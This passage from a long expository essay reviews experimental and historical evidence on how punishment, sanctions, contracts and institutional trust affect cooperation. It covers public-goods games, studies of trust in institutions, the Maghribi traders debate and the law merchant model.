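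Without punishment, cooperation in this game declines over the rounds. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) cites a review of 12 such experiments. Average contributions in the first rounds were between 40 and 60 per cent of the endowment, but in the last round 73 per cent of the 1,042 participants gave nothing. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) attributes the decline to imperfect conditional cooperation. Many people will contribute if others do, but they want to contribute slightly less than the others, so the average keeps falling.

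A sanction could stop this decline if someone paid for it. In 1986 the social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi let participants in a public-goods game contribute voluntarily to a sanctioning system, so they faced the second-order problem with real money. Ramalingam (2014), in *An individualistic approach to institution formation*, counts this design among the early work on the question.

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, questioned the assumption that people cannot keep promises they are tempted to break unless an outsider enforces them. The title alludes to Thomas Hobbes, who wrote that covenants without the sword are but words. Participants drew on a shared resource, as herders do on a common pasture, and the experimenters varied whether they could talk, fine one another, or both. Gürerk (2007), in *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas*,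 cites this study and Yamagishi's as evidence that even simple sanctions can increase cooperation once they are in place. But Ostrom and her co-authors kept the same people together for an unknown number of rounds, so participants could build reputations. Fehr and Gächter point out that a selfish player in such a group may gain from punishing a cheat, because the cheat may behave better later.

Fehr and Gächter removed that motive in some sessions by having a computer form new groups of four at random before every round. Their 112 students played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, some starting with punishment and others without, and knew how long each part would last. In the punishment rounds, players saw what each of the others had contributed and could then assign them punishment points. Each point cut the target's earnings for the round by 10 per cent. One point cost the punisher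 one token, and ten points for the same person cost 30. A selfish player would never pay to punish a stranger, so standard theory predicts no punishment and no contributions.

| Average contribution, out of 20 | Without punishment, all rounds | Without punishment, last round | With punishment, all rounds | With punishment, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New group every round | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
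| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |

Keeping the same players together raised contributions, and allowing punishment raised them more. In fixed groups, 82.5 per cent of players contributed all 20 tokens in the last round with punishment, while 53 per cent of the same people contributed nothing in the last round without it.

A little punishment is enough to remove the gain from free riding. A free rider among three full contributors earns 44 tokens instead of 32. If each of the other three assigns one punishment point, the free rider loses 13.2 tokens, more than the 12 gained, and each punisher pays one token. In practice the punishment was harsher. Players in fixed groups who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 points on average, which would cut earnings of 44 tokens to about 14.

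Contributions jumped in the first round in which punishment was possible, before anyone had been punished, and dropped in the first round after the experimenters removed it. The instructions did not say that anyone would punish, so players must have guessed that others would be angry enough to pay to do it. Their τ was therefore fairly high, even though the institution had no officials and no track record.

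### Punishment of cooperators

Players can also punish people who contribute. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a similar game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 places, including Boston, Nottingham, Minsk, Riyadh and Muscat. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Each token a player spent on punishment took three from the target.

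Players punished free riders to a fairly similar degree everywhere. But in some places they also punished people who had contributed as much as they had, or more, which is called *antisocial punishment*. It was rare in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham. In Muscat and Athens, at the other extreme, players punished generous contributors about as hard as free riders. Revenge explains part of this. Players who were punished more in one round were more likely to punish cooperators in the next. They did not know who had punished them, but they could guess that it was the high contributors.

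Without punishment, average contributions ranged from 4.9 to 11.5 tokens across the 16 places. With punishment, the range was much wider, from 5.8 tokens (29 per cent of the endowment) to 18 (90 per cent), and in some places the chance to punish did not increase cooperation. Where antisocial punishment was common, free riders who were punished raised their contributions less (the correlation across places was −0.87). This is expected from the calculation about wrongful fines, because a player who may be fined whether or not they cooperate has less reason to cooperate.

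Herrmann and his co-authors also found more antisocial punishment in countries where the rule of law was weak and where people were more tolerant of acts such as tax evasion. They suggest that punishment benefits a group only if strong norms of cooperation support it. The study had only 16 groups of students, so it is hard to tell which of the many differences between countries matters. But the results are evidence against the view that people everywhere will enforce cooperation well if given the means.

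One remedy is to let fewer people punish. In a later experiment in which groups set up their own institutions, Fehr and his co-authors found that antisocial punishment almost disappeared when judges decided on the punishments. A judge has less reason than an ordinary player to take revenge for a fine, but the group has to trust one person's judgement.

### A choice between two sets of rules

In most of these experiments, the experimenters decided whether there would be sanctions, but firms and states can often decline to join an institution or leave it later. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested what happens when people have that choice, in an experiment published in 2006 and included in Gürerk's thesis. Their 84 participants played 30 rounds in populations of 12. At the start of every round, each person joined either a group with sanctions or a group without them,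 then played a public-goods game with the group's other members. In the group with sanctions, members could spend tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on punishment took three tokens from the person punished.

Only 37 per cent of participants chose sanctions in the first round. They contributed more than the others (12.7 tokens against 7.3) but initially earned less (38.1 against 44.4), because punishment reduced the average member's earnings by more than nine tokens. Without punishment, the same contributions would have produced earnings of about 47.6. Free riders in the group without sanctions earned the most, 49.7.

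This advantage disappeared as contributions in the group without sanctions collapsed. From the fifth round on, a high contributor in the group with sanctions earned more than a free rider in the group without them. By the last round, 93 per cent of participants had chosen the group with sanctions, where contributions averaged 19.4 tokens. In 27 per cent of moves into that group, the player went from contributing nothing in one round to contributing all 20 tokens in the next.

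About 13 per cent of all participants started this by contributing at least 15 tokens in the first round and also paying to punish people who contributed little. Others then joined in, and 63 per cent of newcomers punished someone as soon as they arrived, although a selfish player would have left the punishing to others. The second-order problem remained but became small, because there was little left to punish as free riding became rare. In the last ten rounds, high contributors who punished earned 98.7 per cent as much as those who did not.

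Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment between 2019 and 2021 with 1,008 participants in seven European cities, using the original software and instructions. They decided in advance that a replication would count as successful if most participants chose sanctions in the last round and the group with sanctions had both higher contributions and higher earnings. Every city except Oxford and Warsaw met all of these criteria. The table gives the results for the last round.

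| City | Chose sanctions | Contribution with sanctions | Earnings with sanctions | Earnings without sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich | 97% | 19.8 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Utrecht | 92% | 18.2 | 49.1 | 41.3 |
| Valencia | 92% | 10.7 | 45.3 | 40.8 |
| Nuremberg | 88% | 18.9 | 50.6 | 42.0 |
| Warsaw | 83% | 18.0 | 45.8 | 41.4 |
| Bologna | 81% | 16.1 | 48.0 | 41.8 |
| Oxford | 64% | 14.4 | 42.6 | 41.3 |

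In Oxford and Warsaw, sanctions raised contributions, but members spent much of the gain on punishing one another. Without punishment, Oxford members would have earned 48.6 tokens from the same contributions, six more than they did. Punishment reduced earnings by five tokens in Warsaw and by less than two in Zurich.

A participant earns 40 tokens in a round if nobody contributes and nobody punishes. In six of the seven cities, members of the group with sanctions earned less than that on average before the fifth round, so they would have been better off with no cooperation and no punishment. An institution of this kind needs members who can bear a loss at the start or who believe that the gains will come.

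That belief can come from evidence. In another experiment in his thesis, Gürerk told participants how an earlier population had fared under the two sets of rules. These participants were significantly less reluctant to join the group with sanctions than people without this information. They also reached full cooperation sooner and lost less to punishment before then. When the alternative he offered was a group with rewards but no punishment, contributions started fairly high and then fell.

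In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl let players set up their own sanctioning institution. In their theoretical model, an institution that binds only some of the players can be an equilibrium, because its members may gain enough from one another's contributions to put up with free riders outside it.

### The effect of a vote

People who choose a rule may obey it more because they chose it, or they may be people who would have obeyed it anyway. These explanations are hard to separate in Gürerk's experiment because the first people to choose sanctions were also more generous. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) found a way to separate them in *Institutions and Behavior*.

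Their participants, 424 people according to Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, played a prisoner's dilemma in groups of four, with partners redrawn at random within the group each round. T, R, P and S were 60, 50, 40 and 10 points. After ten rounds, each group voted on whether to fine anyone who defected on a cooperator, which would cut T to 48. The computer then decided at random whether to count the votes. If the votes didn't count, it chose at random whether to impose the fine. The players learned whether the fine applied and whether their votes or the computer had decided this, and then played ten more rounds.

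The random step makes a fair comparison possible. Among people who had voted for the fine, some played under it because their group had chosen it and others because the computer had imposed it, but all faced the same payoffs. The fine increased cooperation in both cases, but its effect was 40 per cent larger when the group had chosen it.

This weak fine lowered T to just below R, which turned the game into an assurance game, but it did not reduce the loss from cooperating alone. Cooperating was the better choice only for a player whose p was at least 30/32, or about 0.94. Few people trust a stranger that much, so cooperation under the fine depended heavily on what each player expected of the others.

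Dal Bó and his co-authors tested whether a successful vote raises those expectations by revealing that most of the group wants to cooperate, and concluded that this information did not explain the effect. They suggest that the vote may instead make mutual cooperation the obvious outcome to aim for, which would help with the problem of too many equilibria. A later paper, *The Democracy Effect*, confirms the effect in the 2010 data with a different statistical method but finds none in a new experiment, where people worked at a task and their pay did not depend on anyone else's effort. One plausible reading is that a vote helps mainly when people have to guess what others will do.

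### From students to firms and states

In 2012 Francesco Guala, a philosopher of economics, objected that these experiments show what people do when given a way to punish, but not how societies enforce cooperation. In his reading of the anthropological evidence, people in small societies rarely make large personal sacrifices to punish free riders. Instead, they gossip about them, ridicule them and shun them, or agree on a penalty together so that no one has to bear much of the burden or face the offender alone.

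One reply is that punishment should be rare wherever it works. An observer who arrived in the last ten rounds of Gürerk's experiment would have seen little punishment and might have concluded that it did not matter. A second reply is that people also punish free riders outside the laboratory. Fehr and Gächter quote an account of the British miners' strike of 1984, in which mining communities boycotted shops and cinemas and expelled strike-breakers from football teams and bands. But this example also supports Guala, because a whole community shared the burden of the shunning. The experiments are stronger evidence that many people want free riders punished than that individuals will punish them alone when it requires a large sacrifice.

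The stakes in the laboratory are small. Fehr and Gächter's participants earned an average of $34 for about two hours, including a $12.50 show-up fee, and a punishment point could cost less than a dollar. A government that stops trading with a treaty violator may lose billions. Lo Iacono and his co-authors leave open how expensive sanctioning would have to be before their result no longer held, and what effect larger populations would have.

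Firms and states usually know one another, can talk and expect to meet again, which should make cooperation easier for them than for anonymous strangers at computers. But they also know who has punished them. The students in Herrmann's experiment took revenge without knowing whom to blame, and a powerful state that does know could do more damage.

The experimenters also made enforcement unusually easy. The computer showed each contribution accurately as soon as the round ended and deducted every penalty automatically, so nobody could hide a breach, dispute the evidence or refuse to pay. Every player had the same endowment, and none could win the game outright and stop needing the others. Rivals making an agreement without these conditions will probably need more trust than the players did.

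Some of these results should apply to firms and states better than others. The effects of future interaction and of the loss from misplaced trust on cooperation depend on incentives that firms and states also have. Punishment of strangers in the last round of a game depends on anger or a sense of fairness, and a board of directors or a finance ministry may not act on either when punishment is expensive. If so, an institution for firms or states cannot rely on volunteers to enforce its rules and must give someone an incentive to do so.

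## Studies that measure or manipulate trust in institutions

In the punishment experiments, the computer carried out every penalty, so players only had to guess whether others would choose to punish. Outside the laboratory, people also have to judge whether the courts and police will do their jobs. Bo Rothstein, a Swedish political scientist, argues that people who see that officials are fair and effective also come to trust one another. Other researchers have found that contracts and penalties can weaken trust between the people subject to them.

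### What surveys measure

For decades, interviewers in many countries have asked people whether "most people can be trusted" or one "can't be too careful". About 30 per cent of people worldwide say that most people can be trusted. Researchers call this general attitude *social trust*. To measure trust in institutions, they usually ask how much a person trusts the parliament, the courts and the police.

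The answers measure p and τ only roughly. The question about other people is not about any particular party, and someone who says they trust the police may mean that officers are honest or kind, not that they will penalise a breach.

In 1997 the economists Stephen Knack and Philip Keefer compared 29 market economies and found that those with more social trust had grown faster. Trust was higher where incomes were higher and more equal, and where institutions restrained rulers from abusing their power. Membership in clubs and associations, which some political scientists had considered a source of trust, was related to neither trust nor growth.

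This pattern fits Rothstein's argument, but it would also appear if trusting citizens built better institutions, or if prosperity produced both trust and good institutions. Povitkina, Martinangeli and Jagers (2026) point out that most of what is known about how institutional quality affects behaviour comes from comparing countries, which also differ in history and culture, and that experiments are still scarce.

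Migration allows a better comparison, because migrants change institutions but bring their upbringing with them. In *Do Institutions or Culture Determine the Level of Social Trust*, Nannestad, Svendsen and colleagues studied migrants to Denmark from several non-western countries and concluded that institutions, not culture, determine social trust. However, these migrants also moved to a richer, safer country with more trusting neighbours, so better institutions may not be the whole explanation.

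### Following the same people

Researchers can find out which kind of trust changes first by questioning the same people several times in a panel survey. Two Danish panel surveys cover both kinds. One began with 1,030 adults in 1990, and 442 of them answered again in both 1999 and 2008. For the other, researchers went back in 2011 and 2012 to people who had first answered between three and nine years earlier.

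Among people who had the same social trust at one interview, those with more trust in institutions tended to have more social trust at the next. The effect was modest. In the newer survey, a person at the 75th percentile of institutional trust was predicted to score 0.03 higher on a later measure of social trust, which ran from 0 to 1, than a person at the 25th percentile. In the older survey, the same gap in institutional trust predicted a later chance of saying that most people can be trusted that was 6 percentage points higher.

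The analysts then tested whether earlier social trust predicted later trust in institutions. It did not in the older survey. In the newer survey it did in some versions of the analysis, with an effect about half as large as that of trust in institutions on social trust. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant, so the newer survey is weak evidence about which kind of trust affects the other.

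Another analysis compared each person only with themselves at other times, which rules out fixed influences such as upbringing or temperament. People whose trust in institutions rose usually became more trusting of others too, by a similarly modest amount. Something that happened between interviews, such as a burglary, could still have changed both. Danes are unusually trusting, so the result might not hold elsewhere, but later panels from the Netherlands and Switzerland support the same conclusion.

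Trusting people is still different from cooperating with them. Power (2023) studied compliance in Denmark by asking people about specific activities as well as whether they had complied in general. Trust in institutions again mattered for compliance. Earlier work had suggested that trust in other citizens could reduce compliance, but Power concluded from the survey and 21 interviews that the two kinds of trust complement each other.

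### Changing what people believe about officials

Rothstein's explanation is that people judge others by how officials behave. If an official who should be impartial takes bribes, a citizen may conclude that ordinary people are no better. Citizens in a corrupt system may also have to pay bribes themselves, and they know that others do too. Where officials are fair, citizens can expect them to punish cheats whoever they are, and so expect less cheating.

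In *Political Corruption and Social Trust* (2009), Rothstein and Eek tested this argument with students in Sweden, where social trust is high, and Romania, where it is low. The students read eight short scenarios about a person seeking immediate help from an authority. The scenarios varied in whether there was a bribe, who suggested it and whether the person got help. Eek and Rothstein's 2005 working paper describes the Swedish part, which had 64 undergraduates. Bribes reduced trust in the authority and in other people, and the working paper describes the effects as strong. Trust also fell when the person got help, perhaps because immediate help looked like favouritism.

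These results support Rothstein's view that people draw conclusions about their fellow citizens from how officials behave. But each participant read all the scenarios, which made the scenarios' differences easy to notice, and nobody had to risk anything by trusting a stranger.

In *Enhancing feelings of security*, Spadaro, Gangl and colleagues (2020) added a decision with money. They proposed that people who trust institutions feel safer and are therefore more willing to trust strangers. They recruited 94 participants through an Austrian university and gave each of them five coins worth €0.30 apiece. Participants could send any number of the coins to a stranger in an undisclosed country. The experimenters promised to triple the amount sent, and the stranger could then return as much or as little as they liked. Before deciding, participants read an invented report that described the police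 in the stranger's country as either excellent or poor.

The report had a large effect on trust in those police, which averaged 5.15 out of 7 in one group and 2.43 in the other. But it did not significantly change what participants thought of the stranger or how much they sent. Those who read the favourable report sent about 0.3 of a coin more, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Spadaro and her co-authors emphasise an indirect effect instead. People who had read the favourable report felt more secure, those who felt more secure thought better of the stranger, and those who thought better of the stranger sent more. This is weaker evidence than a difference between the groups would have been, because the experimenters assigned the reports at random but not the feelings of security. They also asked about those feelings only after participants had decided how much to send.

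The null result is also limited because the experiment had only 94 people, enough to reliably detect only a medium or larger effect. The police in the story had no power over the exchange, so the experiment tested whether good police improve a stranger's reputation, not whether people trust more when somebody will punish cheating.

Spadaro and colleagues also analysed survey answers from 180,051 people in 16 European countries. Each extra point of trust in institutions, on a scale from 0 to 10, was associated with about a third of a point more trust in other people. Feelings of security, measured by how safe people felt walking alone after dark, accounted for only 4 per cent of this association. If institutions do increase trust in other people, they probably do so mostly in ways other than making people feel safer.

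### When the rule gets the credit

A binding contract can make cooperation safe while hiding whether the other party is trustworthy. Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan tested this in 2002 with a game in which one player could keep $8 or pass it to a second player, in which case it became $24. The second player could split the money equally or keep $20 and return $4. *Doing Away with Lawyers*, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, reports that everyone passed the money when the second player had accepted a binding contract. After two rounds, participants learned that the second player had now rejected the contract, and only about 40 per cent passed the money. Among people who never had contracts, about 86 per cent passed the money at the start, and this share did not fall in the third round.

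Malhotra and Murnighan attribute the drop to how people explain a partner's good behaviour. The obvious explanation is that the partner is trustworthy, unless a binding contract is already enough to explain the behaviour.

A made-up example illustrates this explanation. Suppose half of all partners always cooperate, and the other half cooperate only half the time unless a binding contract forces them to cooperate every time. A's initial p is then 0.75. After two cooperative rounds without a contract, A should think there is an 80 per cent chance that this partner always cooperates, which raises p to 0.9. Under a binding contract, both types cooperate, so A learns nothing about which type the partner is. If the contract then ends, p for the next round is still 0.75.

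In this example the contract prevents trust from growing but does not destroy any, so this effect cannot fully explain a fall to 40 per cent, far below the 86 per cent among people who had never had a contract. The experiment's design added another cause, because the second player had turned down a promise they had earlier been willing to make, which is a good reason to suspect them. The result therefore probably overstates the harm that would follow if a contract simply expired.

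Malhotra and Murnighan suggest non-binding contracts, which state what each side expects but leave both free to break their word, so keeping it is evidence of good character. *Are non-binding contracts really not worth the paper* (2006) describes an experiment with one-off deals in which people traded more when contracts bound nobody than when they bound some players.

### Lifting a sanction

In *Undermining trust and cooperation*, Mulder and colleagues (2006) introduced a penalty for defection in groups and then removed it. In three experiments, people who had experienced the penalty trusted their fellow group members less than people who had not. According to Chen, Pillutla and Yao (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Cooperation Inducing and Maintaining Mechanisms in Public Goods Dilemmas*, the participants received no information about what the others had done. The groups without a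 penalty therefore could not have learned to trust by seeing others cooperate, so the penalty itself must have lowered trust. Mulder and her co-authors argue that a penalty makes people think others act in their own interest.

Lower trust did not reliably lead to less cooperation. Chen and co-authors report that Mulder's participants cooperated no less after the penalty ended than people who had never faced one. However, Mulder and her colleagues found a harmful effect where trust had been high at the start. Chen and co-authors ran two further experiments, with rewards in some groups and penalties in others, and let participants see what others gave. Mizuno and Shimizu (2023) tested only a penalty, on 200 students in Japan, and registered their prediction of a harmful effect in advance. The table shows average contributions as a share of the maximum possible.

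| Experiment | With sanctions | After their removal | Same stage, never any sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Hong Kong | 56% | 39% | 53% |
| Chen and colleagues, United States | 60% | 31% | 30% |
| Mizuno and Shimizu, Japan | 71% | 38% | 29% |

Contributions fell sharply each time. In Hong Kong they ended up lower than in groups that had never had sanctions, while in Japan they were slightly but not significantly higher. Mizuno and Shimizu had found no harmful effect in an earlier experiment either. They thought this might be because its participants had first seen one another cooperate without a penalty, so this time they imposed the penalty from the first round, as in Hong Kong. They still found no harmful effect. They suggest that a penalty may also teach people that free riding is wrong, which could offset the loss of trust.

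The evidence that trust falls is more consistent, but the effect may be small. In Chen's American experiment, trust averaged 2.98 out of 7 in groups with sanctions, 3.34 in groups with no intervention, and 3.72 in groups that received an email from a supervisor appealing for cooperation. The significant result came from comparing the sanctioned groups with the other two sets combined, so some of the gap reflects the higher trust in the groups that received the appeal. The appeal also affected behaviour for longer. Contributions in those groups were still at 50 per cent a week later in the game, after the sanctions in other groups had ended.

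Sanctions may be hard to give up even when they do no lasting damage. Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues found in *The effect of feedback on support for a sanctioning system* (2005) that people who already had sanctions were more pessimistic about what their group could achieve and strongly supported keeping them, regardless of feedback on how the group was doing. In *Fighting Noncooperative Behavior in Organizations* (2006), Mulder, van Dijk and De Cremer report that the harm from sanctions also depends on how much people trust the authority that imposes them.

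An authority can influence how much people cooperate after it removes a sanction. *Maintaining cooperation through vertical communication of trust when removing sanctions* (Posten, Uğurlar and colleagues, 2025) reports public-goods experiments with 2,823 people in total. Participants played one round with a sanction and usually one without. The experimenters told some participants that they were removing the sanction because they trusted most people to invest enough. Across the main experiments, these participants contributed on average 25 per cent more than those who received no explanation. They also reported more trust in the other players.

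Participants who heard that the experimenters did *not* trust people contributed about as much as those who heard nothing. Perhaps people already expect others to defect once a sanction ends, so they learn nothing new from an expression of distrust. Some participants who heard an expression of trust may have contributed more just to please the experimenters. However, contributions also rose when the trust was expressed by another participant, who had held the power to punish and removed the sanction. Most of the experiments had only one round after the removal, too few to show whether expressing trust still helps once people have seen others defect.

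### Enforcement as a substitute for trust and as its source

Some theorists think enforcement substitutes for trust, because people who can rely on a penalty don't have to ask whether their partner is honest. Others, including Rothstein, think enforcement builds trust, because people who have dealt safely with strangers come to think better of them. Part of the disagreement is about what trust means. Researchers who find that sanctions crowd out trust usually measure whether people believe that others *want* to cooperate. But p also includes cooperation out of fear of a fine, so a sanction can raise p while it lasts and still make people think worse of each other's motives.

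*How Contracts Influence Trust and Distrust* (Lumineau, 2017) describes a similar divide among studies of business contracts. A contract threatens penalties, but it also clarifies who will do what, which prevents misunderstandings that could look like bad faith. WashU's *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships* reports that Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger surveyed managers and concluded that contracts help form the basis of trust between firms. But managers choose their contracts, so a survey cannot easily show whether a detailed contract creates a good relationship or merely accompanies one.

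Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *The Complementarity between Trust and Contract Enforcement* by varying both trust and enforcement themselves. Their 629 participants, mostly students in Zurich, traded in markets of seven employers and ten workers, nearly always for 15 periods. An employer offered a wage and asked for a level of effort from 1 to 9, but the worker could always do less. A trade at full effort produced an expected joint gain of 71 points, compared with 14 at the lowest effort.

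To vary trust, the experimenters showed employers real results from an earlier experiment. Some saw a session in which well-paid workers had worked hard, and others saw one in which workers had done little whatever they were paid. They ran each version with three levels of enforcement.

| Enforcement | What employers could rely on | Effect of higher initial trust |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Nothing: wage promises did not bind them, and identities changed every period | None |
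| Medium | Binding wage promises | Higher gains at first, which then faded |
| Strong | Binding promises and a record of each worker they had employed | Large gains, lasting until near the end |

Under weak enforcement, employers paid the promised wage in only 13 per cent of trades with high trust and 11 per cent with low trust. Workers soon stopped believing them. Employers' trust in their workers made almost no difference to effort, which averaged 2.6 with high trust and 2.5 with low trust.

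Under medium enforcement, trusting employers paid more and some workers responded with more effort, but too few did so to make the higher wages profitable. These employers slowly learned this and cut their offers. Under strong enforcement, they could profit by offering high wages to workers with good records. Employers who began with little trust could have done the same, but they offered low wages from the start and never learned which workers would have worked harder for higher ones.

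Better enforcement therefore had little effect when trust was low, and more trust had no effect when enforcement was weak. But in a further treatment, enforcement became strong enough to substitute for trust, because employers who had begun with low trust could see the results of every worker in the market. Trust in the other party matters most when enforcement is neither very weak nor very strong, as in the earlier calculation of the effect of a fine.

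A record of past conduct may also build trust in a way that a penalty does not. In experiments that simulated an online market, Kuwabara found that reputation systems strengthened people's trust in others in general, while contract enforcement did not. A trader with a good record has usually had chances to cheat, so others can credit the trader with honesty. By the same reasoning, an inspectorate that publishes evidence of compliance gives the parties some reason to trust each other, provided they think a violation was possible.

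## Field and historical studies of merchants and commons

Medieval merchants often had to trust agents and buyers whom no court could reach, and villagers in many countries have shared pastures and fishing grounds for generations with little help from a state. Economists cite some of these groups as evidence that rivals can enforce their own rules. But the surviving records are incomplete, and historians disagree about how the most famous groups enforced theirs.

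### The Maghribi traders

In the eleventh century a group of Jewish merchants from North Africa and Sicily, whom scholars call the Maghribi traders, did business across the Muslim Mediterranean. A merchant in Fustat (Old Cairo) could save himself a voyage by sending goods to an agent in Palermo. But the agent could report a lower price than the buyer had paid and keep the difference, and the merchant was too far away to check.

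Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, argued that the traders solved this problem with a *coalition*. Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, quote his definition, under which members hired only other members as agents and none would hire an agent who had cheated a member. If a known cheat later traded on his own account, agents could cheat him without damaging their own reputations.

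Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, uses a game-theoretic model to explain why a merchant would turn away a capable agent who had cheated someone else. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an agent can steal goods worth 60, and the merchant expects to employ him for four more voyages. After that, an agent with a good name can expect six voyages with other merchants in the group, but a known cheat can expect none. If agents earn a bonus on each voyage, an agent with a good name loses ten bonuses by stealing, while a known cheat loses only four. A bonus of 6 is therefore enough to keep the agent with a good name honest, but the known cheat needs 15. The merchant saves money by avoiding the cheat, as long as finding another agent costs little, so nobody has to make a sacrifice to punish him.

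This reasoning holds only if merchants expect each other to refuse to hire a cheat. If they think others will hire him anyway, he has as much to lose by cheating again as any other agent, and they have no reason to avoid him. The coalition had no officials, so trusting the institution meant expecting other members to turn cheats away. Greif thinks merchants in Genoa did not have this expectation and relied more on courts.

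### The dispute over the letters

Almost everything historians know about these traders comes from the Cairo Geniza, a room in a Fustat synagogue where people left unwanted papers that might contain the name of God. The historian Moshe Gil published 818 letters and other documents from it.

Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, was accused of embezzling a Maghribi's money. In one letter he complained that a former business associate was ashamed to receive letters from him, and in another he wrote that nobody in the region would go into partnership with him. Greif presented this as a case of collective punishment.

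Edwards and Ogilvie replied that none of Greif's examples shows a coalition at work. They pointed out that the traders could use Jewish courts and, beyond them, Muslim ones, and that the Muslim authorities sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. Their 2012 journal version, *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, is more moderate and concludes that the traders combined reputation with legal action, much as European merchants did, and that some of the traders belonged to a network of trusted associates with no clear membership.

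Greif (2012) replied in *The Maghribi traders* by going through the disputed cases one by one. Edwards and Ogilvie had relied on a translation in which someone heard the accusation against Abūn in a "court". Greif points out that the original word is *majlis*, which could mean any gathering place, and that the usual term for a law court was different.

Greif also counted at most four legal disputes between Maghribi merchants and their agents in all the sources that Edwards and Ogilvie cite, while about 15 per cent of the content of the merchants' letters is about how other traders had behaved. Edwards and Ogilvie think the low count proves little, because records from Muslim courts were in Arabic script and were less likely to end up in the synagogue's storeroom. Greif answers that it held many documents in Arabic script, including legal ones, but hardly any about disputes with agents.

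Neither side can settle the matter by counting lawsuits. As Greif himself notes, a court may hear few cases because it is useless or because everyone fears it. Gürerk's experiment raised the same difficulty, since punishment became rare once it had worked.

The two sides also disagree about how closed the group was. Edwards and Ogilvie found examples of Muslim partners and agents, but Greif calculates that Muslims made up between 1 and 2 per cent of those in the documents. In Genoa between 1155 and 1164, by comparison, non-Genoese carried or sent at least 18 per cent of the value sent abroad through agents. The gap is large, although the first figure is a share of people and the second is a share of money.

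Later researchers have mostly accepted that reputation mattered but have revised the account of how it worked. Goldberg (2011), in *Making Reputation Work*, finds that the business community did use its collective power to enforce agreements, but rather differently from how Greif proposed. Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, studied more than 200 letters and argues that the traders did not need to be one close-knit group, because a few strong links between their local clusters could carry news of misconduct over long distances. Bernstein thinks such a network could have supported trade with little or no use of courts.

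There is therefore fairly strong evidence that bad news about traders spread and cost them business, but much weaker evidence that a closed group with a shared rule took the place of courts.

### The law merchant model

Gossip becomes less reliable as a trading community grows. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, modelled a community so large that no two traders meet twice. Each trade is a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone cheats if traders know nothing about a new partner, but if everyone's past conduct is known, traders can punish a cheat they have never met, and patient traders stay honest.

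Milgrom and his co-authors add a judge who keeps records but cannot force anyone to do anything. Before a trade, each party can pay the judge to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment. An honest party who is cheated can pay to appeal, but only if they made this query before the trade. If the appeal is valid, the judge awards damages and records any refusal to pay them. Traders refuse to deal with anyone who has an unpaid judgment.

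Subtracting each player's mutual-defection payoff of 2 from every payoff makes the running example fit this model. An honest trade is then worth 1 to each party, cheating an honest partner is worth 2, being cheated is worth −2, and not trading is worth 0. Suppose a query and an appeal cost 0.5 each, and half of any damages is lost before reaching the victim. Suppose also that δ is 0.75 and the judge orders a cheat to pay 1.2, so the victim receives 0.6.

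| Step | Payoff from following the system | Payoff from not following it |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the partner's record | 0.5 (an honest trade minus the fee) | 0 (the partner will not trade honestly) |
| Trading honestly | 1 | 0.8 (2 from cheating, minus 1.2 in damages) |
| Appealing after a loss | 0.1 (0.6 in damages, minus 0.5) | 0 |
| Paying the damages | 0.3 (future trade worth 1.5, minus 1.2) | 0 (no future trade) |

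Each step is in the interest of the person who takes it. If traders could appeal without querying, they could save the fee and leave others to check for cheats. Under the rule, a trader who skips the query loses the judge's protection, so the partner has no reason to be honest.

The damages must cost the cheat between 1 and 1.5. If they are lower, cheating is still profitable, and if they are higher, the cheat would rather give up trading than pay. Victims would expect this and stop appealing, so the judge would never hear about the cheating. A court that cannot seize property therefore has to keep its penalties below the value of staying in the market.

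When the system works, nobody cheats, so nobody pays for appeals or damages. The only regular expense is the query, though in this example it takes half the gain from an honest trade. Milgrom and his co-authors show that the system can also work under much worse conditions. In one of their examples, a δ of 0.9 is still enough even though cheating pays seven times as much as honesty, an appeal costs three times the profit from an honest trade, and half of any damages is lost in transfer.

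A dishonest judge could threaten to invent an unpaid judgment against a trader who doesn't pay a bribe. In the model, a trader who pays once expects the judge to demand a bribe every time after that, which makes future trade worthless. That trader's best option is then to cheat today's partner and ignore the damages, for a payoff of 1.5 minus the bribe. A trader who refuses misses today's trade but keeps future trade worth 1.5, so refusing is better however small the bribe. The judge would get no bribe and lose the query fee, and so has no reason to make the threat.

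This protection does not stop a trader who has cheated from bribing the judge to hide it. The trader can then cheat again and share the proceeds with the judge. Milgrom and his co-authors say this is probably the hardest kind of corruption to prevent, and their model does not solve it.

### What happened at the Champagne fairs

Milgrom and his co-authors based their model partly on the fairs of Champagne, which were the centre of European trade for much of the thirteenth century. Six fairs a year rotated among four towns, and merchants from Italy and Flanders met there to exchange spices and cloth. Milgrom and his co-authors acknowledged that merchants at the fairs did not have to query a judge before each contract, but argued that control over entry served the same purpose, because a merchant with an unpaid judgment could not get in.

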